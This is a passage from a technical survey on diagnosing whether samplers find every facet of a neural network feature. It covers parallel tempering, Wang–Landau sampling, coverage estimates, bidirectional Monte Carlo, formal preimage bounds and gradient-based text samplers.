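In *CREPE*, He, Jeha and colleagues (2025) replaced temperatures with the noise levels of a diffusion model. To exchange images between two levels, their sampler adds noise to the cleaner image, removes noise from the noisier one, and accepts or rejects the pair. The top level is pure noise, which is easy to draw afresh. Their targets include the model's own distribution multiplied by exp(reward), which has the same form as Zhou and colleagues' soft target. They demonstrated the method on 512 by 512 pixel images and report that the images remain diverse after burn-in,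 whereas sequential Monte Carlo tends to lose diversity. A neuron's activation could replace the reward, but neither group tried this.

### Diagnostics for a temperature ladder

*From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* (2026) notes that parallel tempering depends strongly on the temperatures and on how often the sampler attempts swaps. The usual check is the fraction of attempted swaps that the sampler accepts. If it accepts almost none, the temperatures are too far apart for hot chains to help cold ones, and if it accepts almost all, they are closer than necessary.

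According to Tawn and colleagues, the theoretically optimal acceptance rate for temperature swaps is 23.4%, but the derivation assumes that every chain explores its own temperature level instantly, which they consider almost certainly false in practice. A chain that did so could never miss a facet, so the derivation excludes the problem this section is about.

Acceptance concerns only neighboring levels. A round trip is a journey from the hottest level to the coldest and back, and a researcher can count them by following each image's position on the ladder. Syed, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Reversible Parallel Tempering*, show that the order of the swaps greatly affects how many occur. Number the levels from 0 and group the neighboring pairs by whether the lower number is even or odd. If the sampler chooses between the even and odd pairs at random, images wander up and down,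 and crossing N levels takes about N² attempts. If it alternates between them, images tend to keep moving in the same direction. As the number of levels grows, the round-trip rate then approaches

1 / (2 + 2Λ)

Λ, the global communication barrier, is approximately the sum of the rejection rates between neighboring levels. With Λ = 3, the ladder completes about one round trip every eight iterations. Syed and colleagues recommend spacing the levels to make the round-trip rate as high as possible. Their formula for this rate assumes that the chains explore efficiently within each level, an assumption they don't expect to hold exactly.

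However, an image can make a round trip without crossing a barrier. *Parallel Tempering on Optimized Paths* (2021) describes the round-trip rate as a measure only of communication between levels. If the hottest level is at T = 2, a chain there crosses the 20-point barrier only about once in 22,000 steps, but images can travel up and down the ladder thousands of times without leaving A. The swap rule depends only on scores, so the acceptance rate can look ideal throughout.

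Recording the facet each time an image returns to the coldest level is more informative. If some trips start in A and end in B, the ladder is moving images between facets, and the number of switches helps show how well it estimates the facets' proportions. If every trip returns to A, B may not exist, or no level may have found it. The chance that a trip finds B depends on how much probability B has at the hot levels, which can be far less than its 10% share of the target.

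### Narrow facets disappear when heated

Heating changes the proportions between modes as well as the barriers between them. In d dimensions, a Gaussian mode with standard deviation σ in every direction has a peak height proportional to σ^(−d). Raising the density to the power β changes the height to σ^(−dβ), while the volume the mode occupies remains proportional to σ^d. Its probability is therefore proportional to

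σ^(d(1−β))

When two modes have equal probability at β = 1, the wider one gains at every other level of the ladder. For two well-separated modes in 100 dimensions, one half as wide as the other, the ratio is 2^(−100(1−β)):

| Inverse temperature β | Temperature | Narrow mode's probability relative to the wide one's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2⁻¹⁰, or 0.001 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 2⁻²⁵, or 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
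| 0.5 | 2 | 2⁻⁵⁰, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2⁻⁸⁰, or 8 × 10⁻²⁵ |

Even a chain that samples its distribution perfectly at T = 2 will essentially never visit the narrow mode, so it has no samples from that mode to pass to the colder chains. The mode has half the probability at T = 1, but the barrier keeps the cold chain from reaching it.

Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering*, prove that tempering between two Gaussian modes of unequal width is slow for any choice of temperatures. As the number of dimensions grows, the chance of crossing between the modes shrinks exponentially at every inverse temperature β of at least 0.5, while the narrow mode's share of the probability shrinks exponentially at every β below 0.5. They define a mode's persistence as its probability when heated divided by its probability under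 the target, capped at 1. Tempering is slow at any set of temperatures when a mode has low persistence and a high barrier separates it from the rest of the distribution.

Even a small difference in width can have a large effect. In a code of 4,096 numbers, a mode only 1% narrower than another in every direction would fall to about a billionth of the other's weight at β = 0.5. Real facets probably vary in far fewer directions, which would weaken the effect. Still, a neuron that responds both to a general texture and to one particular logo could plausibly have one very broad facet and one very narrow one. Nobody seems to have measured the widths of a neuron's facets.

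The usual checks don't reveal when tempering has missed a narrow mode. Woodard and colleagues point out that the hottest chain may mix rapidly and the sampler may accept many swaps while every level stays in the wide mode. R-hat doesn't help either if the narrow mode has a small basin and all the ladders start outside it. Woodard and colleagues suspect that finding very narrow peaks at unknown locations is NP-complete, in which case tempering would fail only where every other sampling method also fails.

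Heating only the activation doesn't solve the problem. Lee and Santana-Gijzen (2025) note in *Sampling from multimodal distributions with warm starts* that the same bottleneck can occur when the ladder leads to a prior. In the earlier example, a facet appears in one of every million images from a generator but holds 99.8% of the target's probability. Its share is only about 2% at β = 0.5 and one in a million at β = 0. The hottest chain would need about three million independent draws for a 95% chance of finding it. A chain at an intermediate level could find it sooner, but only if the gradient happens to lead there.

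### Where tempering is reliable

In their companion paper, Woodard and colleagues give four conditions that together guarantee fast convergence:

- Each chain explores quickly within any single mode.
- The hottest chain moves quickly between modes.
- Neighboring levels overlap.
- No mode loses too much of its probability on the way up the ladder.

Swap acceptance rates test the overlap between adjacent levels. Facet labels at the hottest level show whether the chain moves between modes the researcher already knows about. Narrow facets violate the last condition, and no statistic computed from the draws can test it for a mode the ladder has never visited. Son's theorem likewise assumes that both wells keep a non-negligible share of the probability at every temperature used.

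Modes that have the same shape and are equally probable automatically satisfy the last condition. Mirror images of a dog would qualify if the neuron and the prior treat left and right alike. Tempering should therefore be good at moving between a dog and its mirror image, which researchers seldom need, and less dependable at finding a second facet whose mode has a different shape.

Several methods restore the balance between modes, but they need to know where the modes are. Tawn and colleagues replace the heated density π(x)^β with

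π(x)^β π(μ)^(1−β)

where π is the target density and μ is the peak of the mode to which x belongs. The extra factor compensates for the height of each peak, so Gaussian modes keep their proportions at every temperature. The method requires a list of peaks, and the compensation is only approximate for modes with other shapes.

Lee and Santana-Gijzen start from one known point in each mode and run the ladder in the opposite direction. At the coldest level, the distribution has sharp peaks around the known points, and the chain jumps directly between them. The remaining levels gradually widen the peaks until only the target is left. At each level, the sampler estimates the weight of every mode and corrects for it, so none disappears. They prove that the running time grows only polynomially if each starting point represents its mode well.

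These methods could be useful for estimating the facets' proportions once a researcher has an example of each facet to start from, but they don't establish which facets exist. Lee and Santana-Gijzen cite a proof that, for some targets built from Gaussians of different widths, every algorithm without such starting points needs exponentially many evaluations of the target or its gradient.

### Visiting every activation level

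Wang–Landau sampling, a method from physics, makes a chain spend equal time at every level of activation without changing the temperature. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied it to image classifiers that tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Such a classifier outputs one number, the logit, whose sign indicates the digit.

Let S(y) be the logarithm of the number of possible images with logit y. If a chain visits each image x with probability proportional to exp(−S(y(x))), the rarity of a logit and the extra weight on its images cancel out, and every logit is equally likely. This is the flat-histogram rule. Since S is unknown, the sampler has to learn it during the run:

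1. Divide the range of logits into bins and set the estimate of S to zero in each. Liu and colleagues used 400 bins, from −300 to 100.
2. Propose a changed image x′ and accept it with probability min(1, exp(S(y(x)) − S(y(x′))) · q(x|x′)/q(x′|x)), where q is the probability of proposing each change.
3. Add a fixed amount to S in the bin where the chain now is, and count the visit. The more often the chain visits a bin, the less likely it is to return there.
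4. When the visit counts are roughly equal, reset them, halve the fixed amount and start another iteration. Liu and colleagues considered the counts flat when the largest and smallest differed by less than the average.

The original algorithm changes random pixels. Their version uses the network's gradient to choose changes that are likely to lead to rarer logits.

They first checked the sampler on black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels. There are only 2²⁵ of these, about 34 million, so they could run every one through the network. The estimated distribution of logits matched the full count almost exactly, which is strong evidence that the sampler can count inputs correctly in a small space. They don't have a proof that it converges.

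The next experiment used images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of gray. For a small convolutional network with 97.8% test accuracy, the gradient version covered logits from −55 to 18 within two iterations. The original version covered only −55 to −53 after 60 million steps, which took about ten days. Almost all possible images had logits near −55. Images with a logit of 18 were rarer by a factor of about e⁵⁵⁰⁰, so a sampler that changes pixels at random has practically no chance of finding one.

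Real test digits had logits between −20 and 12, well inside the range the gradient version covered. Liu and colleagues grouped the sampled images into ranges five logits wide and took 200 from each, with 50,000 pixel changes between samples to reduce correlation. They inspected hundreds of these images and found no recognizable digits. Their published procedure starts every iteration from a real test image, so the chain had started at a digit and moved away from it.

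The sampler was probably not at fault. It samples uniformly from all possible images within each bin, and digits are a vanishingly small fraction of them. Without a realism requirement, almost all of the preimage set is noise. However, images with higher logits more often had black backgrounds, which suggests that the network relies partly on the background to classify digits.

The results for ResNet-18, a larger network, are less complete. The sampler first covered logits from about −220 to −33, then reached a sharp drop in the number of images, so Liu and colleagues ran it separately on the range from −30 to 20. That run had not converged, and they drew no firm conclusions from it.

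A chain can visit every activation level without visiting every kind of input at each level. A realistic prior would remove most of the noise but not this problem. In the running example, A and B have the same distribution of activations, so a chain could produce a flat histogram without ever leaving A. Flattening might still improve coverage indirectly, because it keeps pushing the chain down to low activations, from which it could climb into a different facet. A flat histogram doesn't show whether the chain has changed facets.

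### Flattening a quantity that separates facets

A researcher could instead flatten the distribution of a quantity that differs between facets, such as an embedding coordinate. Metadynamics, a technique from molecular simulation, does this by adding a penalty at each value the chain has visited, which pushes later samples toward new values. *METALICA* (Omidi, Gsponer and colleagues, 2026) combines metadynamics with He and colleagues' exchange between noise levels. The penalties are known, so researchers can reweight the samples afterward to recover the original proportions.

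One test of the method used a diffusion model that generates protein shapes to look for unfolded versions of a very stable protein. An ordinary run of 20,000 samples contained one unfolded shape. When the method penalized the fraction of the folded protein's internal contacts that a shape kept, 6,000 samples contained about 680. Sequential Monte Carlo with the same budget found none. In a one-dimensional test, the method also sampled a mode ten million times less probable than its neighbor.

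These gains are much larger than more ordinary samples could give, but the researchers knew that unfolded shapes existed and chose a quantity that distinguishes them. Omidi and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs such a quantity. For a neuron, penalizing a coordinate that separates human faces from dog faces could push a chain from one to the other. If houses have the same values on that coordinate as faces do, the penalty does not push the chain toward houses.

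## What evidence of coverage can come from outside the chains?

Whatever the temperature, samples can't reveal a facet that no chain has entered. Evidence of such a facet has to come from other sources, such as photographs, features whose facets the researcher already knows, or the network's weights. Most of this evidence concerns whether a facet is present, which is what the claim "this neuron detects only X" depends on.

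### Comparing the samples with photographs

A researcher can pass a large collection of photographs through the network, keep those that activate the neuron within the chosen range, and set 200 of them aside at random. The sampler must not use these 200 photographs as starting images or to train its prior. The researcher then counts a photograph as missed if no sampled image lies within a fixed distance of it in an embedding.

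If all 200 photographs have a close match, the true miss rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation used earlier for missing facets. If three have no close match, the upper limit rises to 3.8%.

These limits apply only to photographs like those in the collection. A facet that accounts for one in 1,000 activating photographs has an 18% chance of appearing among the 200, and a facet absent from the collection can never count as missed. The prior may lack the same facet. If one collection without medical scans supplies both the test photographs and the prior's training images, the samples will probably contain no scans, and their absence will not lower the recall. Taking the test photographs from a different source reduces this risk.

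The result also depends on the maximum distance that counts as a match. Suppose 5% of the photographs show facet B, the samples contain no images of B, and the maximum distance is so large that 80% of the B photographs match an image of A. Then only 1% of photographs count as missed, and there is a 13% chance that the 200 photographs include none of them. A researcher can test the distance by deleting a known facet from the samples, such as all the dog faces. If the dog photographs still match the remaining samples, the distance is too large.

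Samples can miss a photograph because the sampler failed to explore or because the target gives that kind of image very little probability. Starting a new chain at the photograph helps distinguish the two cases. If the chain stays nearby and scores as high as the other chains, the sampler had probably missed a mode. If it soon drifts into a facet the other chains had already found, the photograph was probably not typical of the target. Photographs also contain things that merely accompany what the neuron detects, which *Feature Visualization* gives as a reason to optimize images instead of relying on a dataset. If a neuron responds to fur, a photograph of a dog on a beach might count as missed only because no sample shows a beach.

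Activation atlases depend on a dataset in the same way. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) made one in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* by passing a million ImageNet training images through GoogLeNet and recording a whole layer's activations at one random position in each image. They arranged these activations on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and optimized an image to match each average. An atlas for a single neuron could use only the image positions where that neuron is active.

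Carter and colleagues warn that an atlas shows only activations that occur in the sampled data, and that a badly chosen grid can hide important features in the averages. They usually used a million records but found that 100,000 were often enough. That judgment is about the overall map, but a combination that occurs once in 100,000 images would still be missing from the smaller set 37% of the time.

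Atlases can nevertheless reveal facets that few people would think to look for. One showed a detector that seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to "great white shark". They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and the classification changed to the predicted class in about two in five of the patched photographs. Such an experiment is much stronger evidence than the resemblance in the atlas alone.

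### Testing the sampler on known facets

Another approach is to test the sampler on a feature whose facets the researcher has chosen. No published study seems to have done this for feature visualization, but such a feature is easy to build from two existing detectors, for example a classifier's "volcano" and "bell pepper" neurons. If their activations are f₁ and f₂, the combined feature is

g(x) = ln(exp(f₁(x)) + exp(f₂(x) − c))

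At T = 1, the target for g is exactly a mixture of the targets for the two separate neurons. The constant c controls how rare the second target is in the mixture, and raising it from 0 to 2.2 makes bell peppers nine times less probable relative to volcanoes. Adding the activations would not work as well. If each neuron reaches 50 on its own, an image with both a volcano and a pepper would score 100, and the sampler would mostly draw such combinations. With the formula above and c = 0, that image scores only 50.7.

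The researcher runs the sampler on g without giving it the identities of the component neurons, then counts how many of the planted facets it finds. If it finds all of 20 planted facets, its failure rate on facets of that kind is below 14% with 95% confidence. A real neuron's missing facet may be much narrower or have a smaller basin, so the planted facets should include some that are rare and hard to reach. Each component neuron can also have several facets, so g may have more facets than the planted list includes. Real neurons with more than one documented facet, such as the GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, can serve as further tests, though their lists of facets may also be incomplete.

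*Score-Repellent Monte Carlo* (2026) applies a similar test to a model of handwritten digits. A separate classifier with over 99% accuracy assigns each sampled image to one of ten digits. The sampler has no access to this classifier. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of digits sampled so far and a uniform distribution. It is 0 if every digit is equally common and 2.3 if all the images show the same digit.

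This score depends on both whether each digit appears and how often. If a sampler never produces one digit and produces the other nine equally often, the score is 0.105. The score is about the same if all ten digits appear but one takes up 26% of the images and the other nine are equally common. Counting the facets directly is a better way to judge whether any are missing. Equal shares are the right standard only if the model makes all the digits equally probable.

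### What recent benchmarks measure

General benchmarks for samplers also use targets with known modes. *Sampling from multi-modal distributions on Riemannian manifolds with training-free stochastic interpolants* (2026) uses targets on curved spaces that have two modes of known weight. It draws 4,096 samples and reports the error in the larger mode's share. It gives every sampler the same number of target evaluations, so that a method can't do better just by running longer.

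Standard samplers can fail even on small problems. In *Nonlocal Hamiltonian Dynamics on Sparse Lévy Graphs* (2026), a conventional MCMC sampler and a Langevin sampler with an accept/reject rule both spent their last 5,000 iterations in one of two equally probable wells. On a target with four equal modes, the conventional sampler found all four, but their shares ranged from 16% to 35% instead of being 25% each. The paper's method was within 0.1 percentage points of the correct shares on both targets.

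Grenioux and colleagues compared several kinds of sampler on their target with shares of two thirds and one third. Sequential Monte Carlo recovered the shares accurately until the dimension and the distance between the modes both became large. Parallel tempering lost accuracy more slowly but used about 20 times as much computation. A diffusion-based sampler did best in the highest dimensions. Grenioux and colleagues suggest this is because its intermediate distributions keep the modes' shares the same, whereas ordinary tempering changes them.

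They tuned every sampler using true samples from the target, which a researcher studying a neuron doesn't have, so the results are closer to a best case. They argue that a sampler that fails on such a simple target is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. Success is much less informative, because a neuron's facets have little in common with two Gaussian modes.

Other benchmarks check presence directly. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) places small balls around reference points in the target and checks which contain samples. On a target with four narrow modes, two of them far from where the samples started, one training method reached all four but also put many samples in the gaps between them. For images, the equivalent would be showing every facet along with many unnatural blends of them, so a presence score needs a separate check on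 sample quality.

That benchmark reports presence separately because ESS can be close to its maximum even when modes are missing. This version of ESS is computed from importance weights, which are each sample's target probability divided by its probability under the sampler. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* gives the example of a sampler that exactly reproduces one of eight modes. It missed 87% of the target, but its ESS was 0.99 out of a possible 1 because the weights were nearly constant across its samples.

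### Counting the clusters that appear only once

Known facets test the sampler, but they don't tell a researcher how much of a particular neuron's target is still unseen. Good–Turing estimation, a method that originated in codebreaking, addresses this directly. The researcher divides n independent draws into clusters and counts the clusters that contain exactly one draw. If there are N₁ of these, then

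probability that the next draw belongs to a new cluster ≈ N₁ / n

With 400 draws and six single-image clusters, the estimate is 6/400, or 1.5%.

This works because each draw is a small test of whether the others had already covered everything. A draw would have been new to the other 399 only if none of them was in its cluster, which is true for a fraction N₁/n of the draws. If another five clusters contain exactly two images each, the standard error of the estimate is about one percentage point.

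For chains stuck in one mode, the estimate can be badly wrong. Let qₖ be the probability that a draw from the sampler falls in cluster k. The average value of N₁/n is then

Σ qₖ(1 − qₖ)ⁿ⁻¹

A cluster that the sampler never enters has qₖ = 0 and adds nothing to the sum, however large its share of the target. In the running example, 400 draws from chains stuck in A might fall into ten clusters of dog poses, with dozens of images in each. No cluster has exactly one image, so the estimated unseen probability is zero, but the true value is 10%.

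Correlated draws cause a similar error even when the chains do move. If a chain enters a rare cluster once and stays there for 20 steps, the cluster contains 20 images and no longer counts as a singleton. The number of singletons also depends on the clustering method. K-means with ten clusters will rarely put an image in a cluster by itself, while a very fine clustering can create new clusters from small changes in background.

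One remedy is to run 400 chains from independent starting points and keep only the last image from each. If six clusters then contain only one image each, another chain would have about a 1.5% chance of ending in a new cluster. This is a useful rule for deciding when to stop a search. Like Hill and colleagues' rule, though, it limits only the size of the undiscovered basins, not their share of the target.

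*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* uses singletons in this way. It runs an optimizer from many random starts to find the target's peaks, and estimates the probability around each peak from its height and curvature. It then compares those probabilities with the sampler's draws. The search looks complete if peaks reached by only one start account for less than 5% of the probability found, and if quadrupling the number of starts adds less than 10% to both the number of peaks and their total probability.

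Across 60 tests with known answers, 16 searches passed these checks, and in 15 of them the estimate of the missing probability was within one percentage point of the truth. The other was a small search whose estimate was off by 29 percentage points. It found only four of the eight modes and had no singletons to indicate that it had missed the rest.

The method would be difficult to apply to a neuron. Calculating the curvature at a peak takes about as many gradient calculations as there are dimensions, so each peak in a code of 4,096 numbers would need thousands. The method also did poorly in a test on a cluster of 13 atoms, which has about 1,500 stable arrangements. Each set of 6,000 starts found fewer than 450. At the higher temperatures tested, the arrangements found by the first 500 starts held only 3% to 4% of the probability held by those found in all 6,000. Image targets also have enormous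 numbers of peaks, so a search may cover an equally small part of them.

### Estimating the total mass from both directions

Another way to look for missing probability is to estimate the unknown constant in p(x). For the soft target p₀(x)exp(βf(x)), this constant is the total mass Z, the average of exp(βf(x)) over images from the prior. An estimate of Z that leaves out a facet is too small, so comparing it with a reliable upper estimate would reveal the missing mass.

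Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, estimate the total mass from above and below. For a neuron, the lower estimate would work like this:

1. Draw an image from the prior and give it a weight of 1.
2. Raise β by a small amount δ and multiply the weight by exp(δf(x)).
3. Take an MCMC step at the new β.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches its full value.

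The final weight equals Z on average, but when that average depends on rare runs with very large weights, a typical run underestimates Z. For example, the earlier facet appears in one of every million images but has an activation 20 points higher than the rest. At β = 1, runs that never find it underestimate Z by a factor of about 500. Large overestimates are rare. The chance of overestimating ln Z by more than 3 is below e⁻³, or about 5%.

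Running the procedure backward gives the upper estimate. The reverse run starts with an image drawn exactly from the target and lowers β to zero. The final weight now averages 1/Z, so its inverse typically overestimates Z. With enough intermediate levels, the two estimates meet. Grosse and colleagues consider ln Z well determined once the upper and lower estimates of it agree to within about 1.

That is accurate enough for comparing statistical models, the method's original purpose, but not for finding facets. Runs that miss 10% of the target underestimate ln Z by only 0.105, and runs that miss 63% underestimate it by 1.

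The bigger obstacle is getting an exact draw. Grosse and colleagues explain that a lower limit only requires finding regions of high probability, whereas an upper limit requires a researcher to "demonstrate the absence of any additional probability mass". To get an exact draw, they choose a model's parameters at random from the prior and generate data from them. Those parameters are then an exact draw from the distribution of parameters given that data. This method generally isn't available for a neuron's target, so a researcher would have to start from a photograph that activates the neuron.

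The running example shows what goes wrong. Suppose chains can cross between A and B only at the hot end of the ladder, and B's share there is either 25% or one in a million. With many small steps, the estimate depends only on which facet is at the cold end of the run, where a forward run finishes and a reverse run starts:

| Facet at the cold end | Estimate if B has 25% at the hot end | Estimate if B has one millionth at the hot end |
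|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 × Z | 0.9 × Z |
| B | 0.4 × Z | 100,000 × Z |

Each entry is the facet's share of the target divided by its share at the hot end. In the middle column, a reverse run that starts at a photograph of B gives 0.4 × Z, which is below Z and therefore not an upper limit. The guarantee applies only to the average over exact draws from the target, nine tenths of which would come from A and one tenth from B. The reciprocals of the estimates then average to 1/Z, since 0.9/1.2 + 0.1/0.4 = 1. The researcher would already have to know the facets' shares to choose photographs in those proportions.

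Reverse runs from photographs are still useful when a facet nearly disappears at the hot end. In the right-hand column, forward runs almost always finish in A and give 0.9 × Z, while a reverse run from B gives a value more than 100,000 times larger. A gap that large shows that the ladder will practically never reach B. A reverse run from a photograph of A also gives 0.9 × Z, so the two directions look as if they agree perfectly. The researcher therefore needs a photograph of the missing facet to start from, and the obvious candidates are photographs that matched none of the samples.

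Exact draws are possible for some output neurons. If the target is the prior multiplied by the classifier's probability for "volcano", the researcher can generate an image from the prior, pick a class at random according to the classifier's probabilities, and keep the image if the class is "volcano". Each kept image is an exact draw from the target. With 1,000 equally common classes, this takes about 1,000 images per draw. For the facet that appears once in a million images, a similar procedure would take about a million.

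Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016) show in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* that the average gap between the two estimates also puts an upper limit on how far the sampler's output can be from the target. Exact draws are unavailable for real data, so they fit the model to the real data, simulate similar data from it, measure the gap on the simulated data and check that the sampler behaves the same way on both. For a neuron, a feature with planted facets could take the place of the simulated data, though whether the result carries over to the real neuron would still be a judgment.

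Comparing estimates of the total mass also can't show whether the facets have the right proportions. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* proves this for a related method, which compares the sampler's estimate of Z with a reference estimate. In its experiments, samplers that reached every mode but misallocated up to 64% of the probability had an estimated missing mass of exactly zero.

### Proving where activating inputs can lie

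The methods so far evaluate the network at a limited number of images. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* proves that such methods can never rule out further modes, because a target with an extra mode could look the same at every image checked. Diagnostics of the draws have much the same limit. Formal verification avoids it by using the network's weights to prove statements about every input in a region.

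These methods approximate a preimage set in two ways. An under-approximation contains only inputs that activate the feature, while an over-approximation contains all of those inputs and possibly some that don't activate it. A researcher looking for missing facets needs the over-approximation, because it proves that no activating input lies outside it. An under-approximation can prove that a whole region activates the feature, but a single sampled image is enough to prove that a facet exists.

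Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, compute both for networks of ReLU neurons, which output z when their input z is positive and 0 otherwise. The method first works out limits on z for each neuron. If z is always positive or always negative in the region, the neuron is already linear. If z can be anywhere from −1 to 3, the method encloses the output between two straight lines, for example 0 below and 0.75(z + 1) above. Combining these lines through all the layers gives

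a·x + b ≤ f(x) ≤ a′·x + b′

for every x in the region. Inputs with a·x + b ≥ z₁ form an under-approximation of those with activation at least z₁, and inputs with a′·x + b′ ≥ z₁ form an over-approximation. Where the two differ too much, the method splits the region in two and calculates tighter lines for each part.

Both approximations are valid whenever the method stops, which is a major advantage over MCMC. The difficulty is scaling to large networks. According to *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), computing the exact preimage set is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logical puzzle. Zhang and colleagues report that an exact method took over 3,000 seconds on a network with two inputs and two layers of ten neurons. Their approximations took about one second and were within about 10% of the true area.

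*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to small versions of the convolutional networks that most image classifiers use. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) covers networks built from Bernstein polynomials instead of ReLU neurons, including one trained to imitate part of the small language model TinyBERT.

| Method | Network | Inputs that vary |
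|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Controllers with two layers of up to 256 neurons | A few measurements, such as position and speed |
| Björklund and colleagues | Three layers of 300 neurons, or three convolutional layers and one other | A patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels in a 32 × 32 image |
| Albool and Shoukry | An imitation of a TinyBERT block and classifier | Inputs to the imitation |

A 6 × 6 color patch has 108 numbers, compared with 154,587 for a CaffeNet image. The guarantee for the TinyBERT imitation doesn't extend to TinyBERT itself, and Albool and Shoukry check the connection between the two only by experiment. A simplified copy of a neuron made in the same way might have failed to learn exactly the facet in question.

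An over-approximation in pixel space would not show which facets exist, even if it could be computed at a large enough scale, because most of the inputs in it would be noise, like the handwritten-digit classifier's highly activating images that contained no recognizable digits. Applying the bounds to an image generator's codes would exclude most of the noise, but the method would then have to handle the generator and the network together, and it would cover only images the generator can produce.

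The share of the preimage set's volume that is covered, the usual measure of quality, is also a poor guide to facets. Zhang and colleagues and Björklund and colleagues often aim for 90% for an under-approximation, but the remaining 10% could contain an entire facet. Both groups estimate the volume from random inputs, which works only if some of them activate the feature. Björklund and colleagues let inputs be weighted, which could represent a prior, but warn that the estimates become unreliable when the weights leave an effective sample size far below the number of draws. A prior that favors natural images over random pixels would almost certainly reduce the effective sample size that much.

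Formal bounds are more practical for questions about a single image. Suppose a sampled image shows a dog, and the researcher wants to know whether its eyes are necessary for the neuron's response. On a small enough network, the method of Björklund and colleagues could let the pixels around one eye take any values and calculate which patterns keep the activation above z₁. If the under-approximation includes every possible pattern, that eye is unnecessary in that image, and further sampling could not overturn the result.

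## Do the same checks work for text inputs to language models?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers visualize its features by finding texts that activate them. R-hat and ESS need only one number per sample, so their formulas work on text unchanged. But a text sampler can't take small steps, so its chains get stuck more easily.

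### Why there is no small step

The soft target can keep the form p₀(x)exp(βf(x)), where the prior p₀(x) is now the probability a language model assigns to the whole text. Researchers can calculate this prior exactly by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens, each given the tokens before it, which is an advantage over most image priors.

The Langevin step has no direct counterpart for text, because a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. *Efficient Informed Proposals for Discrete Distributions via Newton's Series Approximation* (2023) notes that discrete distributions have no natural neighborhood in which to define a gradient. The smallest possible edit replaces a whole token, which can make the text less fluent and lower the activation at the same time. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) gives the example of an important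 word that consists of two tokens. Replacing either token alone ruins the word, although replacing both could improve fluency and activation.

Some text samplers move through a continuous space and convert the result back into tokens. Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021) warn in *Oops I Took A Gradient* that the continuous version can be much harder to sample, and that good mixing there may not mean good mixing among the original discrete inputs. Diagnostics for such a sampler should therefore use the converted texts.

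### One step of Gibbs-with-Gradients

Grathwohl and colleagues' own sampler, Gibbs-with-Gradients, edits tokens directly and uses the gradient only to choose which edits to try. Let U(x) = log p₀(x) + βf(x), which is the log of the target without its unknown constant. The sampler represents each token as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The network can also process lists with other numbers in them, so U has a gradient G, with one entry for every position i and every vocabulary token j. One step works like this:

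1. For every position i and every token j, estimate how much U would change if j replaced the current token a. The estimate is dᵢⱼ = Gᵢⱼ − Gᵢₐ.
2. Pick one replacement at random, with probability proportional to exp(dᵢⱼ/2). Call the new text x′.
3. Calculate U and its gradient at x′. This gives q(x|x′), the probability of proposing the reverse edit.
4. Accept x′ with probability min(1, exp(U(x′) − U(x)) · q(x|x′)/q(x′|x)). Otherwise keep x.

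With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 12-token text has about 600,000 possible single-token edits. One gradient gives estimates for all of them, but computing the exact values would take about 600,000 runs of the network.

Suppose an edit raises U by 2, and the sampler proposes it with probability 0.02 but proposes the reverse edit with probability 0.001. The acceptance probability is e² × 0.001/0.02, or 0.37. If the sampler left out the proposal probabilities, it would always accept this edit, and it would spend too much time on texts that its proposals often lead to but rarely lead away from.

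Dividing by 2 in the second step keeps acceptance high. If the estimates were exact, the reverse edit would have dᵢⱼ of the same size and opposite sign, and the two proposal probabilities would cancel the factor exp(U(x′) − U(x)), leaving only the ratio of their normalizing sums, which is usually close to 1.

The estimates assume that U changes linearly, but replacing a token is a large change. Grathwohl and colleagues prove that the sampler mixes at least exp(−LD²/2) times as fast as it would with exact estimates, where L limits how quickly the gradient changes and D is the size of an edit. For a simple grid of interacting units, this factor was 0.67. A token replacement has D² = 2, so with L = 10 the guaranteed factor would be about 0.00005.

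They also tested the sampler on a small model of handwritten digits, for which a specialized sampler provides reliable draws to compare against. Of the general-purpose samplers they tested, only Gibbs-with-Gradients matched those draws, and it had the highest ESS. This is good evidence that it works for black-and-white pixels, but not that it works for sentences.

According to *Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces* (2022), changing one position at a time can be slow, and the straight-line estimate ignores interactions between positions. *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (2022) addresses the slowness by using one gradient to change many positions. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) keeps the accept/reject rule, which PPGN omitted, so that its samplers have the intended stationary distribution.

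### A feature that responds in two languages

Some features respond to the same idea in several languages. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on the word "bridge" in multiple languages.

Suppose a sampler can produce only "the old bridge is closed", its French translation "le vieux pont est fermé", and mixtures that take each of the five words from one sentence or the other. That makes 32 possible texts, with one token per word. The two full sentences activate the feature equally, but the French one is a ninth as probable, so it has 10% of the target probability. Each switch between languages within a text lowers the score by 12, because it makes the text less fluent and reduces the feature's activation.

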